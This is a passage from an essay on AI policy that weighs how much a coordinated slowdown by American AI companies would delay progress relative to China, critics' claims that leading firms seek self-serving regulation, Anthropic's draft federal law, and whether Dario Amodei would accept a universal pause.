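American companies could slow down without China only until their lead ran out. Amodei thinks they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. If the lead is six months and they all halve their pace while Chinese developers don't, the Chinese catch up after a year. By then the Americans have made six months' progress instead of twelve, so the slowdown has delayed them by six months, the same length as their original lead. With a 12-month lead, the delay would be 12 months.

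In his September essay, Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two", which would usually be more than this allows. That helps explain why he also wants to restrict sales of advanced chips to China and stop Chinese developers from copying American models, as The Indian Express describes in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If Chinese developers rely heavily on this copying, an American slowdown would slow them down too, so it could last longer.

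### Who gains from a slowdown

Some critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that regulation suited to firms with large legal teams would let those firms write the rules and then shut others out. Zeteo repeats the suspicion that warnings of doom are also sales pitches. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his September essay, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to build more AI.

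A slowdown that applied equally to all companies could help the leader. If the leader is three months ahead and they all halve their pace, its nearest rival needs six months to reach the leader's current position. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time to work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Anthropic's draft of a federal law gives the critics more grounds for complaint. Mowshowitz judged that it wasn't clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. Under the draft, regulators could block a model that threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Zeteo went too far in reading this as permission to kill up to 50 people, because a threshold for blocking a release in advance doesn't excuse a company from paying for the harm it causes. In November Amodei wrote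 that complying with AI laws shouldn't protect companies from liability, and that states should be free in most areas to go further than federal law.

The suspicion fits these proposals better than it fits Anthropic's delay, which applied to no other company and gave every rival at least six extra weeks. Nor is the suspicion enough to judge whether a rule is good, since a company may profit from a rule that protects everybody.

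Taking up a request from Scott Alexander, Mowshowitz asked Amodei whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer joined it. Amodei has called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but also because he expects great benefits from AI and believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would reject even a pause that bound everyone. If so, Amodei may face a coordination failure over how fast to build AI, but not over whether to build it.
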